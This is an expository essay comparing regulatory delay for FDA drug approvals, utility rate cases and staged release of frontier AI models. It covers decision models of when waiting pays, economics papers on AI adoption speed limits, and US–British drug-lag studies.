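# When delay in approving new technology helps and when it harms: evidence from drugs, utilities and frontier AI

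## Three kinds of regulatory delay and the errors they trade

Regulators decide whether and when a new product reaches the public. In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and a private electric company generally may not raise its prices until a public commission agrees. Developers of artificial intelligence sometimes delay their own releases, withholding a finished model or giving it to a few users first. Economists, physicians and political scientists have debated the harms and benefits of such delays for about sixty years, and most of their evidence concerns medicines.

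The word "delay" covers three different things here. Approval delay is the time during which a company may not sell a finished product because a regulator has not yet cleared it. Regulatory lag, a term from the regulation of utilities, is the time between a change in a company's costs and the regulator's resetting of its prices. The company is already in business and its customers already have the service; only the regulator's response is late. And a developer may delay by its own choice. With a frontier model, meaning an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, the developer can release it in stages to widening groups of users, sit out a fixed waiting period before launch, or slow the research that would produce the next one. (A government could also order any of these, in which case a waiting period starts to look like approval delay.)

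An argument about delay in one of these settings often does not hold in another, because delay has different effects in each. A patient who needs a drug that is still in review goes without it. A household whose power company is waiting for a rate decision still has power, at the old price. A developer that holds back its own model usually cannot stop a rival from releasing one.

### How the FDA clears a drug

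Congress built the American system in two main steps, each after a disaster. In 1937 a liquid medicine, elixir of sulfanilamide, killed patients. The next year Congress forbade anyone to ship a new drug across state lines without first filing an application (U.S. Congress, 1938). The application had to include full reports of the company's safety tests, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. It took effect automatically on the sixtieth day after filing unless officials had postponed the date, to no later than 180 days after filing, or had refused the application after offering a hearing. Companies did not have to show that the drug worked. By 1962 they had filed 13,000 applications, according to *Part III* of the FDA's official history.

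After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress passed the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, which require a company to show that its drug is effective as well as safe. The company must provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which Congress defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, by qualified experts. The amendments also ended the 1938 rule that let an application take effect if officials did nothing, so nobody may sell the drug until officials approve it. Officials have 180 days, or longer if the company agrees, to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing.

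The 1938 law already let officials refuse a drug because the tests were inadequate, or because they had too little information to judge its safety. They did not have to prove the drug dangerous, but they did have to act in time. It is therefore a little too simple to say that the 1962 law moved the burden of proof from the agency to the manufacturer, as summaries usually do, including the National Academies' *Regulatory Authorities for Drug Safety*, a review of the FDA's legal powers. The National Academies also report that the agency found the 180-day limit largely impossible to meet.

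Approval delay in the strict sense covers only the review of the finished application, though critics often count the trials that precede it. Before applying, a company tests a drug on animals, then on people in three phases: usually fewer than a hundred healthy volunteers, then several hundred subjects, then hundreds to thousands over several years. Since 1962 the FDA has also controlled whether a drug can enter human testing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, an attack on the agency from around 1990, concedes that much clinical testing would happen without regulation.

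### How a rate case sets a price

Utilities call for a different arrangement, because a household can rarely switch to another network of wires or pipes. Beecher, in *Economic Regulation of Utility Infrastructure*, describes the method that American commissions mainly use. The company asks for new rates, and the commission goes through its costs for a "test year" in a proceeding that resembles a trial. This is the rate case. The commission decides which costs the company incurred prudently, works out what its plant cost after subtracting depreciation (the rate base), and picks a fair percentage return on that amount. The revenue the company may collect is then a sum:

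RR = r × RB + O&M + D + T

Here RR is the required annual revenue, r the allowed rate of return, RB the rate base, O&M operation and maintenance expense, D the year's depreciation and T taxes. The commission divides the required revenue among customer classes and sets prices to collect it.

Suppose a company has a rate base of $1 billion and an allowed return of 8 percent. Each year it spends $120 million on operation and maintenance, and has $40 million of depreciation and $20 million of taxes. It may therefore collect $260 million a year, and if it sells 2 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is 13 cents per kilowatt-hour. That price holds until the next rate case. If the company cuts its operating costs by $10 million the following year, it keeps the savings and earns 9 percent instead of 8, ignoring any change in tax. If those costs rise by $10 million, it absorbs the loss and earns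 7 percent. Regulatory lag can therefore help or hurt the company, which is why some economists defend it as an incentive to operate efficiently.

Writers on utilities use the term loosely. Beecher lists several other meanings, including the months between a filing and the decision on it. *Regulatory Lag*, a reference entry in the Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation, defines it as the whole interval between rate reviews, which is in effect the longest that prices can go without reflecting a change in costs. A price cap fixes a utility's prices, or their path, for a set number of years regardless of its costs, so the interval is known beforehand and is generally three to five years. Under the traditional American method, the interval has no set end because either side can ask for a new case when profits look too high or too low. The months between filing and decision are the closest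 equivalent in utility regulation to the FDA's review time, but customers keep receiving the service throughout.

### False approval and false withholding

An official who must decide on a product before its effects are clear can err by approving one that does more harm than good (false approval) or by blocking or delaying one that does more good than harm (false withholding).

| | The product does more good than harm | The product does more harm than good |
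|---|---|---|
| **The regulator lets it through** | Correct decision | False approval |
| **The regulator keeps it back or delays it** | False withholding | Correct decision |

Both errors are matters of degree, although the table shows them as all-or-nothing. A useful drug that goes on sale after two years of review ends up in the top left box, but it spent those two years in the bottom left. The harm from that delay depends on how many patients needed the drug and how much better it was than what they took in the meantime. False approvals also vary in length, since officials can pull a bad drug after a month or after ten years.

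Given the same evidence, an official who sets a higher bar will make fewer false approvals and more false withholdings. Counting only one kind of error is therefore little help in judging whether the bar is in the right place. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay by critics of the agency, gives a hypothetical case in which faster approval leads to hundreds of extra deaths from bad drugs but saves thousands of people who get good ones sooner. Those numbers are not estimates, and the same reasoning would favor slower approval if they were reversed. An early Cato Institute essay on the dispute described one school of critics who thought the FDA approved drugs too readily and another who thought it rejected them too readily, and acknowledged that there was no obvious way to decide between them.

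### Who gets the blame

When an approved drug injures someone, the patient and the prescribing doctor can be identified, and the family can talk to reporters or to Congress. People who die because a useful drug is still under review die of heart disease or cancer, as many others do. A statistician may be able to estimate how many the drug would have saved but cannot say which ones, and their own relatives don't know that it would have saved them.

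*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* bases its theory of the agency's behavior on this difference. Reviewers have legal immunity, so they mainly risk their reputations and careers, and the essay argues that false approvals threaten both far more than false withholdings do. False approvals also tend to be noticed and corrected, whereas a good drug can be missing for years without anyone protesting. Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner quoted in *Deadly Overcaution*, was "unable to find a single instance" of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticized approvals were too frequent to count.

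If officials do have these incentives, the effects should appear more in timing than in refusals, because an official can ask for one more study without having to defend a rejection. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) argues that agencies shape policy by waiting to decide as well as by deciding. It notes that the FDA's critics from the 1970s to the 1990s complained about slow approvals, not about rejections.

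Critics' favorite example comes from Henry Miller, a physician who led the FDA team that reviewed human insulin made in genetically engineered bacteria. Eli Lilly applied in May 1982. Miller recalls that the team was ready to recommend approval after four months but that his supervisor refused to sign. In Miller's 2000 account, reproduced in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, the supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but worried about "how bad it will look" to approve the drug so quickly. In a later account, published by the Cato Institute, the supervisor feared that people would say "we rushed it" and that "we'll be toast."

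This is one insider's account of a private conversation. Its wording changes between tellings, and critics of the agency have spread it. In the later telling, the supervisor went on vacation about a month afterwards, Miller took the papers to the division director, and the director signed. The earlier version, as the critics quote it, lacks this ending. Approval came in October 1982, five months after the application, when the average was 30.5 months. If Miller remembers rightly, fear of blame delayed this approval by about a month, though Miller does not know how long the supervisor would have held out if not for the vacation. The story is fair evidence that an official could think this way, but weak evidence of how much such thinking contributed to the 30.5-month average.

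Others consider the same review rushed. Coda Story, a news outlet, objects that the trials had fewer than 400 participants and ran for less than 18 months, and that nobody followed up on an FDA medical officer's request to investigate why seven participants had withdrawn. Miller writes of trials in thousands of diabetics, so the two accounts disagree even about how many people took part.

The visibility argument needs care for two other reasons. First, an approval can have named victims and still be correct. Miller calls the FDA's 1976 approval of a swine flu vaccine a classic false approval because a small number of patients developed temporary paralysis, but also says that the vaccine worked. Whether it did more harm than good depends on how much influenza it prevented. Second, a false approval can also harm people whom nobody can identify, as when a drug slightly raises the rate of a common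 illness.

The argument about the FDA doesn't depend on the public feeling more for an identified person than for a statistic. It needs only that injured patients can complain, while patients who miss out don't know they have anything to complain about. Psychologists long reported that people do feel more for an identified person, but Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated one of the standard experiments on charitable giving with 2,003 people and found no support for the effect. The *Sympathy and callousness* entry in FORRT's atlas of replications records that Maier and colleagues failed in 2024 to reproduce another.

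### The pressure toward speed

Patients sometimes know that a delay is harming them. People with AIDS followed which drugs were in testing, and in October 1988 activists demonstrated at FDA headquarters. *Deadly Overcaution* treats them as the great exception to the rule that the harm from delay goes unseen, and credits them with making experimental drugs easier to get.

The manufacturer of a delayed drug is also an identifiable victim, and it knows quite well how much money it loses each month. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that companies don't dare complain because they fear antagonizing the agency that will judge their next product. Not all companies want faster approval, either. Large established firms have learned to work with the rules and can spread the expense over many products. *Deadly Overcaution* describes this as a barrier to newcomers and mentions firms that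 bribed FDA staff to delay competitors' applications.

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that fund more FDA reviewers, and Congress and the industry expect the agency to decide by set deadlines. The limits became six months for priority drugs and, from 1997, ten months for most others. Missing a deadline mainly hurts the agency's reputation. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter said that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as a deadline approaches. Deadlines discourage caution because anyone can see when the FDA misses one, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to emerge. Carpenter and colleagues found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline.

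Faster routes have also multiplied. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that over half of approved products had used an expedited pathway or a special designation. (Many of those were "orphan" designations, an incentive to develop drugs for rare diseases, so the figure overstates the share that Congress or the FDA meant to hurry.)

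Apart from any concern about blame, an official may delay approval to settle questions while the FDA still has leverage over the company. The National Academies observe that a company will go a long way to meet the agency's requests before approval. After approval, under the law in the mid-2000s, the FDA could not order a new warning on the label and had few options between doing nothing and pressing the company to withdraw the drug.

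### Compared with what, and what happened in the meantime?

Agencies have incentives to move both too slowly and too quickly, so reasoning about their motives cannot settle whether an agency is too slow. That takes measurement, and anyone studying a delay has to specify what they are comparing it with and find out how the time was used.

A late drug can be compared with a country where doctors already prescribe it, with the same country before the law changed, or with the treatment patients received in the meantime, and these comparisons can give quite different estimates of the delay's effect. For a utility, the alternative to regulatory lag might be a commission that resets prices at once. When an AI developer holds back a model, the effect depends heavily on whether a rival launches a similar one the next month.

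A drug application may spend two years in review because it needs further testing or because no one has had time to read it. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 drug applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that review times shortened by 3.3 months for every 100 additional FDA staff. This is a statistical association, not an experimental result, but it suggests that a shortage of reviewers caused part of the delay. Leaving an application unread protects patients only if unfavorable evidence about the drug happens to emerge elsewhere in the meantime. The National Academies point out that people in drug trials often differ in health from those who later take the drug, so even a longer review of the trial data will not show how the drug behaves in a patient who has two other diseases and takes many other medicines.

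## Models of when waiting pays

In the 1970s, economists studying the development of wild land began to formalize when waiting is useful and when it is not. A government that builds on a wild valley cannot restore the wilderness later, and it may not know when it builds how much later generations would have valued that wilderness.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher worked out what this uncertainty implies, and the French economist Claude Henry reached the same result that year. Suppose that building on the land yields $2 million this decade and $4 million in the next. If the land is left wild, it yields nothing this decade and has equal chances of yielding $10 million or nothing in the next. By then, everyone will know which.

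The government does best on average if it waits and builds only if the wild land turns out to be worthless. Waiting has an even chance of yielding $10 million from the wild land or $4 million from building later, so it is worth $7 million on average. Building now is worth $6 million, and keeping the land wild for good is worth $5 million on average. The option value is the gain from keeping the choice open until more is known. Here it is $2 million, the difference between waiting and keeping the land wild regardless.

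The gain from waiting depends on building being costly to undo and on the government learning later what the wild land is worth. If the government could clear the buildings away at no cost, it should build now, collect the first $2 million and still choose freely in the next decade, for a total of $9 million. If nobody would ever find out what the wild land was worth, waiting would bring only $5 million, and the government should build. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* says of this second case that if the ignorance cannot be resolved, there is "nothing to be gained by delay."

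Waiting can also be worthwhile for reasons other than learning, such as when a company knows that equipment will be cheaper next year. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* separates this pure value of postponement from the value of new information.

The result is strongest for all-or-nothing choices. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need changing when a government can develop part of the land rather than all or none of it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

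A more basic difficulty with medicines is that delay is irreversible for patients who die during a drug's review, whereas a government that leaves land wild can still build on it later. Approval can also be irreversible for some patients, so describing either choice as "keeping the option open" does not show that it is better. The calculation has to include the losses from both approval and delay.

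### How long to wait

A small model shows how the calculation works. A product brings a benefit B each month if it is good. With probability p it is bad, and launching it causes an irreversible loss L. Studying it for t months before launch exposes a bad product with probability 1 − exp(−kt), so k measures how fast people learn. The expected cost of waiting t months is

C(t) = (1 − p)Bt + pL exp(−kt)

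The first term is the benefit lost if the product was good all along. The second is the danger that remains after t months of study. The cost is lowest at

t* = (1/k) ln[pLk / ((1 − p)B)]

or at zero if that number is negative.

Let B = 1, p = 0.05 and L = 200, so the harm from a bad product equals the benefit from 200 months of a good one. Launching at once has an expected cost of 10. If k = 0.3, the best delay is about 3.8 months, which cuts the expected cost to 6.8. If those months pass without bad news, the chance that the product is bad falls from 5 percent to 1.6 percent. If k = 0.05, the best delay is zero, even though p and L are unchanged. Waiting 3.8 months would then raise the expected cost to 11.9.

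| Speed of learning (k) | Bad products exposed in the first month | Best delay, in months | Expected cost at the best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 26% | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 63% | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.2 | 1.4 |

When learning is slow, its results aren't worth waiting for. As learning speeds up, the best delay lengthens at first, then shortens because the study finishes sooner. With these values of B, p and L, the best delay is never more than about 3.9 months, whatever the speed of learning.

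Waiting is worthwhile only if pLk is greater than (1 − p)B. At the start, study must prevent expected harm faster than the delay gives up expected benefit. Someone who argues for a delay purely from the size of the danger has accounted for p and L but not for k, the rate of learning. The value of a delay comes from what people learn or fix during it. Repairs fit roughly the same formula. If software maintainers patch flaws before attackers get a new AI model, k is mostly the speed of patching. A repair is worth more than a discovery because the repaired product can go on sale.

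The model treats k as known and constant, but a real regulator has to guess it, and researchers may learn more in the first months of a study than in the last. The model also assumes that the product is worth launching. Here, an immediate launch is justified only if a good product stays useful for at least ten and a half months. Finally, the model assumes that all the harm occurs at launch, which rules out a small initial release that could be monitored and withdrawn if something went wrong.

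### Gradual adoption while society learns

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents a model, motivated by generative AI, in which a new technology can be adopted gradually. Each sector of an economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster but may have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster strikes at a random date, and every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable that technology has become. Some of those sectors then cannot switch back to the old technology.

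An imagined planner, who weighs everyone's gains and losses, starts with a probability μ that a disaster is coming and lowers it as quiet years pass:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Here λ is the rate at which the disaster would arrive if one is coming. The planner moves a sector to the new technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with it, so sectors with little to lose adopt it first. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once the planner is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

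In the paper's numerical example, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the planner discounts the future at 4 percent. The planner initially puts the probability of disaster at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back to the old one. After 20 years without a disaster, the planner's estimate of its probability falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent.

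In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-growing technology is adopted more slowly when its potential damages are large, for two reasons. First, damages rise with capability, so the technology's failures soon become more destructive. Second, when output is growing almost as fast as the planner discounts it, most of the value lies far in the future, and a few years' delay loses little of it. In sectors that would lose less in a disaster than they gain from the technology, faster growth leads to faster adoption.

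Even when damages are large, faster growth delays adoption only in the sectors that adopt later. The paper's equations imply that the first sector switches after about 9 years at 3.8 percent growth and about 18 years at 2.6 percent, because the new technology builds up an advantage sooner when growth is faster.

The decades-long waits in this example depend heavily on the assumption that the two technologies start out equally good, so a sector loses nothing at first by doing without the new one. They are not a forecast. If the new technology started out 50 percent better, the same equations imply that in the slower-growth case about an eighth of the sectors would switch immediately and the last would switch after about 29 years.

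Unregulated firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this, but the regulator would need to know a great deal about each one. A single tax on all sectors slows adoption but doesn't change which sectors adopt first, and these may be the wrong ones. For example, if AI disinformation were profitable for social media companies and terrible for democracy, the companies would still be among the first to use it. For such cases, Acemoglu and Lensman propose a regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk sectors may use the technology freely and high-risk sectors must wait until a set date.

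All of these results assume learning by waiting, meaning that news of a coming disaster arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity and defend it by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. They leave learning from early use to future work, and add that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else prevents misuse.

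### Harms that show only in use

Gans (2024) reverses that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025. In this model of learning by doing, a planner chooses how much AI to adopt in each of two periods. Adoption brings a benefit b per unit and, with probability μ, a larger damage d. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out after the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. With no adoption, the planner learns nothing, however long it waits.

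Suppose that b = 1, d = 5 and μ = 0.3, and that the planner counts a gain in the second period at 90 percent of one today. Full adoption now has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5, which looks like a reason to hold off. But full adoption also reveals whether the technology is harmful. If it is, the planner drops it. If it isn't, as happens 70 percent of the time, the second period brings a benefit of 1, worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 today. The total is +0.13, so the planner should adopt at once despite expecting a loss in the first period. In general, full adoption is best when

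μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

where δ is the weight on the second period. (The January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoffs give a plus.) In the example the limit is 32 percent. Without the chance to learn, it would be 20 percent.

The example works because the planner can undo the adoption. When it can't, anything adopted in the first period goes on doing damage in the second, so learning has a price. With the same b, d and δ, a planner who puts the risk at 15 percent should adopt for about 73 percent of the economy instead of all of it. One who puts the risk at 22 percent would adopt nothing if there were no prospect of learning, but should now adopt for about 44 percent. Gans compares each case with a planner who has no way to learn:

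| How the planner learns | Adoption can be undone | Adoption cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| **By doing** | Adopt faster | Slower if the planner expects a net benefit; faster if it expects a net loss, unless the risk is too high |
| **By waiting** | No change | Slower if the planner expects a net benefit; no change if it expects a net loss |

The case for delay is strongest when adoption is permanent and laboratory testing can find the harm. Gans expects such testing to work when a product behaves in use much as it did in the test, and mentions drugs and building codes. It works less well when people change their behavior in response to the product. A new social media algorithm can look harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once it is widely used. Generative AI may discourage students at first by making schoolwork harder to assess, but later give them new ways to learn.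 A short test would detect only the first effect.

Two of the model's assumptions favor speed. The first is that full adoption always exposes the harm within one period, whereas real harms can take many years to appear even when everybody is using the product. The second is that the chance of discovering the harm is proportional to use, so a trial covering a tenth of the economy is only a tenth as likely to find it as full adoption is. This greatly understates what trials reveal about common problems, because a few thousand users will reveal most of them. It is closer to the truth for rare harms and for those that arise only when nearly everyone has the technology, so a regulator can learn less about these from a limited release.

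Investment in coping with harm, such as better cybersecurity or support for people who lose their jobs, also affects whether waiting is worthwhile. It makes learning by doing less harmful, but also makes the knowledge less valuable, since there is less damage left to avoid. Gans concludes that the more a planner intends to spend on limiting harm, the less it needs to learn beforehand.

### A speed limit that moves

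People learn about most technologies both by using them more widely and by watching them over time, and sometimes they need both. A side effect, for example, may become visible only after enough people have used a product for long enough. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns in both ways. In each period, the firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. It gains more from success or loses less from failure than society does, so it is too eager to expand. The regulator knows no more than the firm, probably knows less, and cannot tell what the firm has learned.

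The regulator could use taxes, subsidies, a fixed ceiling or a mixture. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, given only its own information, and forbids the firm to go further. Below that cap, the firm pays nothing and does as it likes. As the regulator learns more, it raises the cap or leaves it unchanged.

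Their first theorem is that, within the model, no other policy has a better worst case than the speed limit, whatever the firm may be learning and however eager it is to expand. The worst case is a firm that knows nothing the regulator doesn't. The regulator can then do no better than choose the pace itself, which the speed limit lets it do. A firm that knows more may stay below the cap. If it is keener on expansion than society is, it would hold back only because it had seen something worrying or wanted to be able to stop if bad news came later, and society benefits from its restraint in both cases.

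The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its policy. Many rules look good at the start, but the regulator would want to abandon them halfway through. A subsidy that rewards the firm for expanding is one example, since the regulator would later do better by removing the reward and letting the firm stop early. Among policies that achieve the best worst case against both unknown learning and unknown preferences, the adaptive speed limit is the only one that the regulator never has reason to replace. (The proof of this second result requires a finite number of technology levels.)

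*Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), helps explain why they prefer a hard cap to a tax. In its model, the firm learns only by doing. If harms come as rare disasters, each stretch without one makes the firm slightly more confident, and it may always be just confident enough to continue when society, holding the same belief, would stop. A fixed quota limits how bad the outcome can be, but a simple tax on research does not.

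The theorems don't specify where the regulator should set the cap. The right level depends on what the regulator knows, and could be so high that it restrains nobody. The theorems also rest on strong assumptions. One is that scaling is irreversible, which fits knowledge, or a model whose weights people have already downloaded, better than a service that a company can switch off. Another is that the regulator can see how far the technology has gone and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo's analysis has no rival firm, and a regulator that can restrain only some developers may mostly affect which developer reaches a given scale first. They leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would monitor and enforce them.

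They also do not treat their result as a case for slowing AI immediately. In hindsight, they consider the pause that an open letter demanded in 2023 premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and further scaling had taught people a great deal. That is a fair argument about learning by doing, but their 2024 model gives reason not to rely too heavily on the absence of harm, since a run without disasters produces weak but growing confidence.

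Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2026 model can also allow for a harmful technology that may become safe over time, as researchers find remedies or governments write rules. They assume that these repairs happen no faster at a larger scale, and perhaps more slowly. A speed limit then gives time for repairs as well as for learning, and both theorems still hold.

### How much evidence to demand

The regulator also has to decide what evidence is enough to end the wait. In drug trials, the usual rule allows an ineffective drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck, whether it treats a mild complaint or a fatal disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) replaces this fixed rule with a Bayesian decision analysis, which assigns each kind of error a probability and a loss, then looks for the trial with the lowest expected loss. By this analysis, the best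 threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment, and between 1.2 and 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the usual rule.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) give the details in an earlier version under the same title. They considered a drug that either works or does nothing except cause side effects, with even odds at the start. Approving a useless drug costs each patient c₁, which they set at 0.07 for every disease from American data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. Rejecting a drug that works costs each patient c₂, the severity of the disease:

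c₂ = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

They also counted the cost of delay. Each additional person in the trial holds up an effective drug a little longer for everyone who needs it. For a trial of a given size, the drug should pass if its test statistic (its measured advantage over the placebo, in standard errors) is above

z* = s/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/s

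where s is the average score of a drug that works. If the two errors were equally costly, the bar would stand halfway between the average scores of a useless drug and an effective one. A severe disease lowers it. For pancreatic cancer c₂ is about ten times c₁, and the bar falls to 0.59, against the usual 1.96. For prostate cancer it rises to 2.25.

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each arm of the trial |
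|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

By this measure, the 2.5 percent rule was too strict for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases that Montazerhodjat and Lo examined and too lax for the other five. A looser threshold does not necessarily make a trial faster. For 22 of the 25 diseases, the best trial was larger than a conventional trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting a drug that works, which needs 1,345 patients in each arm. The analysis puts so much weight on not missing a good drug that it usually calls for both more patients and a looser threshold. For the most severe diseases, the harm from delay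 carries more weight, and the trials are smaller.

The precise figures are less reliable than the pattern. If a drug for pancreatic cancer starts with a 60 percent chance of working instead of 50, the best threshold rises from 27.9 to 51.2 percent, and more than half of the useless drugs would pass. Severity is also averaged over everyone who has the disease. Millions of men live with prostate cancer, many of them for years, so the average is low, but a drug for advanced prostate cancer would need a much looser threshold than 1.2 percent. Montazerhodjat and Lo used the broad categories because they had no comparable data on subtypes. They also used a single figure for side effects, although some cancer drugs are far more toxic than others.

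The FDA has since drafted guidance on using Bayesian methods as the main way of judging whether a drug is safe and effective. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on a statistics blog, reports that the draft's first approach is to calibrate a Bayesian trial to the conventional error rate for useless drugs. Drafting this guidance does not commit the FDA to letting the threshold vary with the disease.

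## Comparing countries that approved the same drugs at different times

A regulator deciding how long to wait before approving a drug needs some idea of how many patients the delay would harm and how many it would protect. One source of evidence is a drug that went on sale in one country years before another. Its record in the first country can help researchers estimate the benefits that patients in the second country missed and the harms they avoided. Comparing two countries over the same years avoids confusing the effects of regulation with general progress in medicine, but the countries may differ in many ways besides their drug laws.

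### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide without a prescription in 1957. *The health and quality of life of Thalidomide survivors as they age* reports that doctors in Britain prescribed it widely between 1958 and 1961, and that it was marketed there as an entirely safe treatment for morning sickness. The drug injured some 5,000 West German children, many of whom died young, and at least 10,000 children worldwide. These figures, which leave out many deaths in the womb, come from *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, a history of a later drug dispute.

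The American firm Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA in 1960 to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, kept asking for more evidence, which restarted the 60-day review period under the 1938 law several times (WTOP, *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies*, 2024). In late November 1961, more than a year after the application, German reports linked the drug to birth defects. The company never put it on the American market.

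Thalidomide still reached the United States despite the delay. Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* reported that 1,231 American doctors had received it "for investigational use only." Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* describes millions of pills sent out for "so-called clinical trials."

Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, estimated that approving thalidomide might have caused another 10,000 to 19,000 American casualties. The lower figure applies the worldwide injury rate to the United States, and the higher one applies the West German rate. Both may be too high, because West Germans could buy the drug for four years, while an American launch in late 1960 would have come only about a year before the German reports of harm. The toll could still have run into the thousands.

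Gieringer, a critic of the FDA, also argues that the escape was largely luck. Of 22 later animal experiments, 13 failed to reveal the danger, so further laboratory tests might well have missed it. In *Regulation and Drug Development*, Wardell and Lasagna similarly argue that the tests Congress demanded in 1962 would not have prevented such a tragedy. Kelsey was right that the evidence was inadequate, but the decisive evidence came from women who took the drug in West Germany and other countries. If every country had waited, Americans might have been among the first to discover the harm.

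### Counting the drug lag

Drug lag is the later arrival of a medicine in one country than in another, which critics usually blame on slower approval. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, studied it by comparing new drugs in Britain and the United States. Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, covered the decade from 1962 to 1971 and found that nearly four times as many drugs had become available only in Britain as only in the United States. Wardell and Lasagna give the full count, for 180 drugs in nine areas of medicine:

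| Status at the end of 1971 | Britain ahead | United States ahead |
|---|---|---|
| On sale in both countries | 43 drugs, by 2.8 years on average | 25 drugs, by 2.4 years on average |
| On sale in only one | 77 drugs, for 3.3 years so far | 21 drugs, for 3.2 years so far |

Another 14 drugs reached both countries in the same year. Across all 82 shared drugs, the United States lagged by an average of only about nine months. Most of the difference came from drugs that only one country had, sometimes for many years. The asthma drug metaproterenol, for example, went on sale in Britain in 1962 but not in the United States until 1973.

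The gaps were widest for heart, respiratory and digestive drugs and for diuretics. Each country had a similar number of cancer drugs that the other lacked, and Wardell and Lasagna found none of them outstandingly good or bad. By mid-1974 the differences had narrowed in most areas, and the British lead in antibacterial drugs had disappeared.

Kaitin, Mattison and colleagues (1989), in *The drug lag*, repeated the comparison for 1977 to 1987. Britain was first with 114 drugs and the United States with 41. The average British lead, for drugs that both countries eventually had, was 60.7 months, against 28.9 months when the United States was ahead. Only the count of drugs exclusive to one country had become more even, at 70 to 54. The net lag was 1.9 years in both 1978–82 and 1983–87, but it varied a great deal by type of drug:

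| Type of drug | British lead, 1977–87 |
|---|---|
| Respiratory | 5.1 years |
| Cardiovascular | 3.2 years |
| Central nervous system | 3.2 years |
| Anticancer | 2.9 years |
| Anesthetic and analgesic | 2.0 years |
| Gastrointestinal | 2.0 years |
| Endocrine | 1.4 years |
| Anti-infective | 0.8 years |

Critics also liked to rank countries. Wardell, in *More Regulation or Better Therapies?*, an article from 1979, pointed out that the United States was the 51st country to approve the tuberculosis drug rifampin and the 106th to approve the antibacterial co-trimoxazole. These rankings are striking but say little about the length of a delay. Wardell and Lasagna list the United States as the 50th country to get lithium for manic depression, yet it was only a year behind Britain. (Wardell's 1979 article makes it the 41st.)

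### From dates to patients

Getting a drug a year earlier helps patients only if the drug works and doctors prescribe it well. Wardell and Lasagna acknowledged that there was hardly any reliable data on the results of treatment. They counted Britain's four-year lead with clofibrate, which lowers blood fats, as a distinct advantage "provided that clofibrate is indeed useful in preventing vascular disease." A large American trial had just failed to show that clofibrate helped people who had already had a coronary occlusion.

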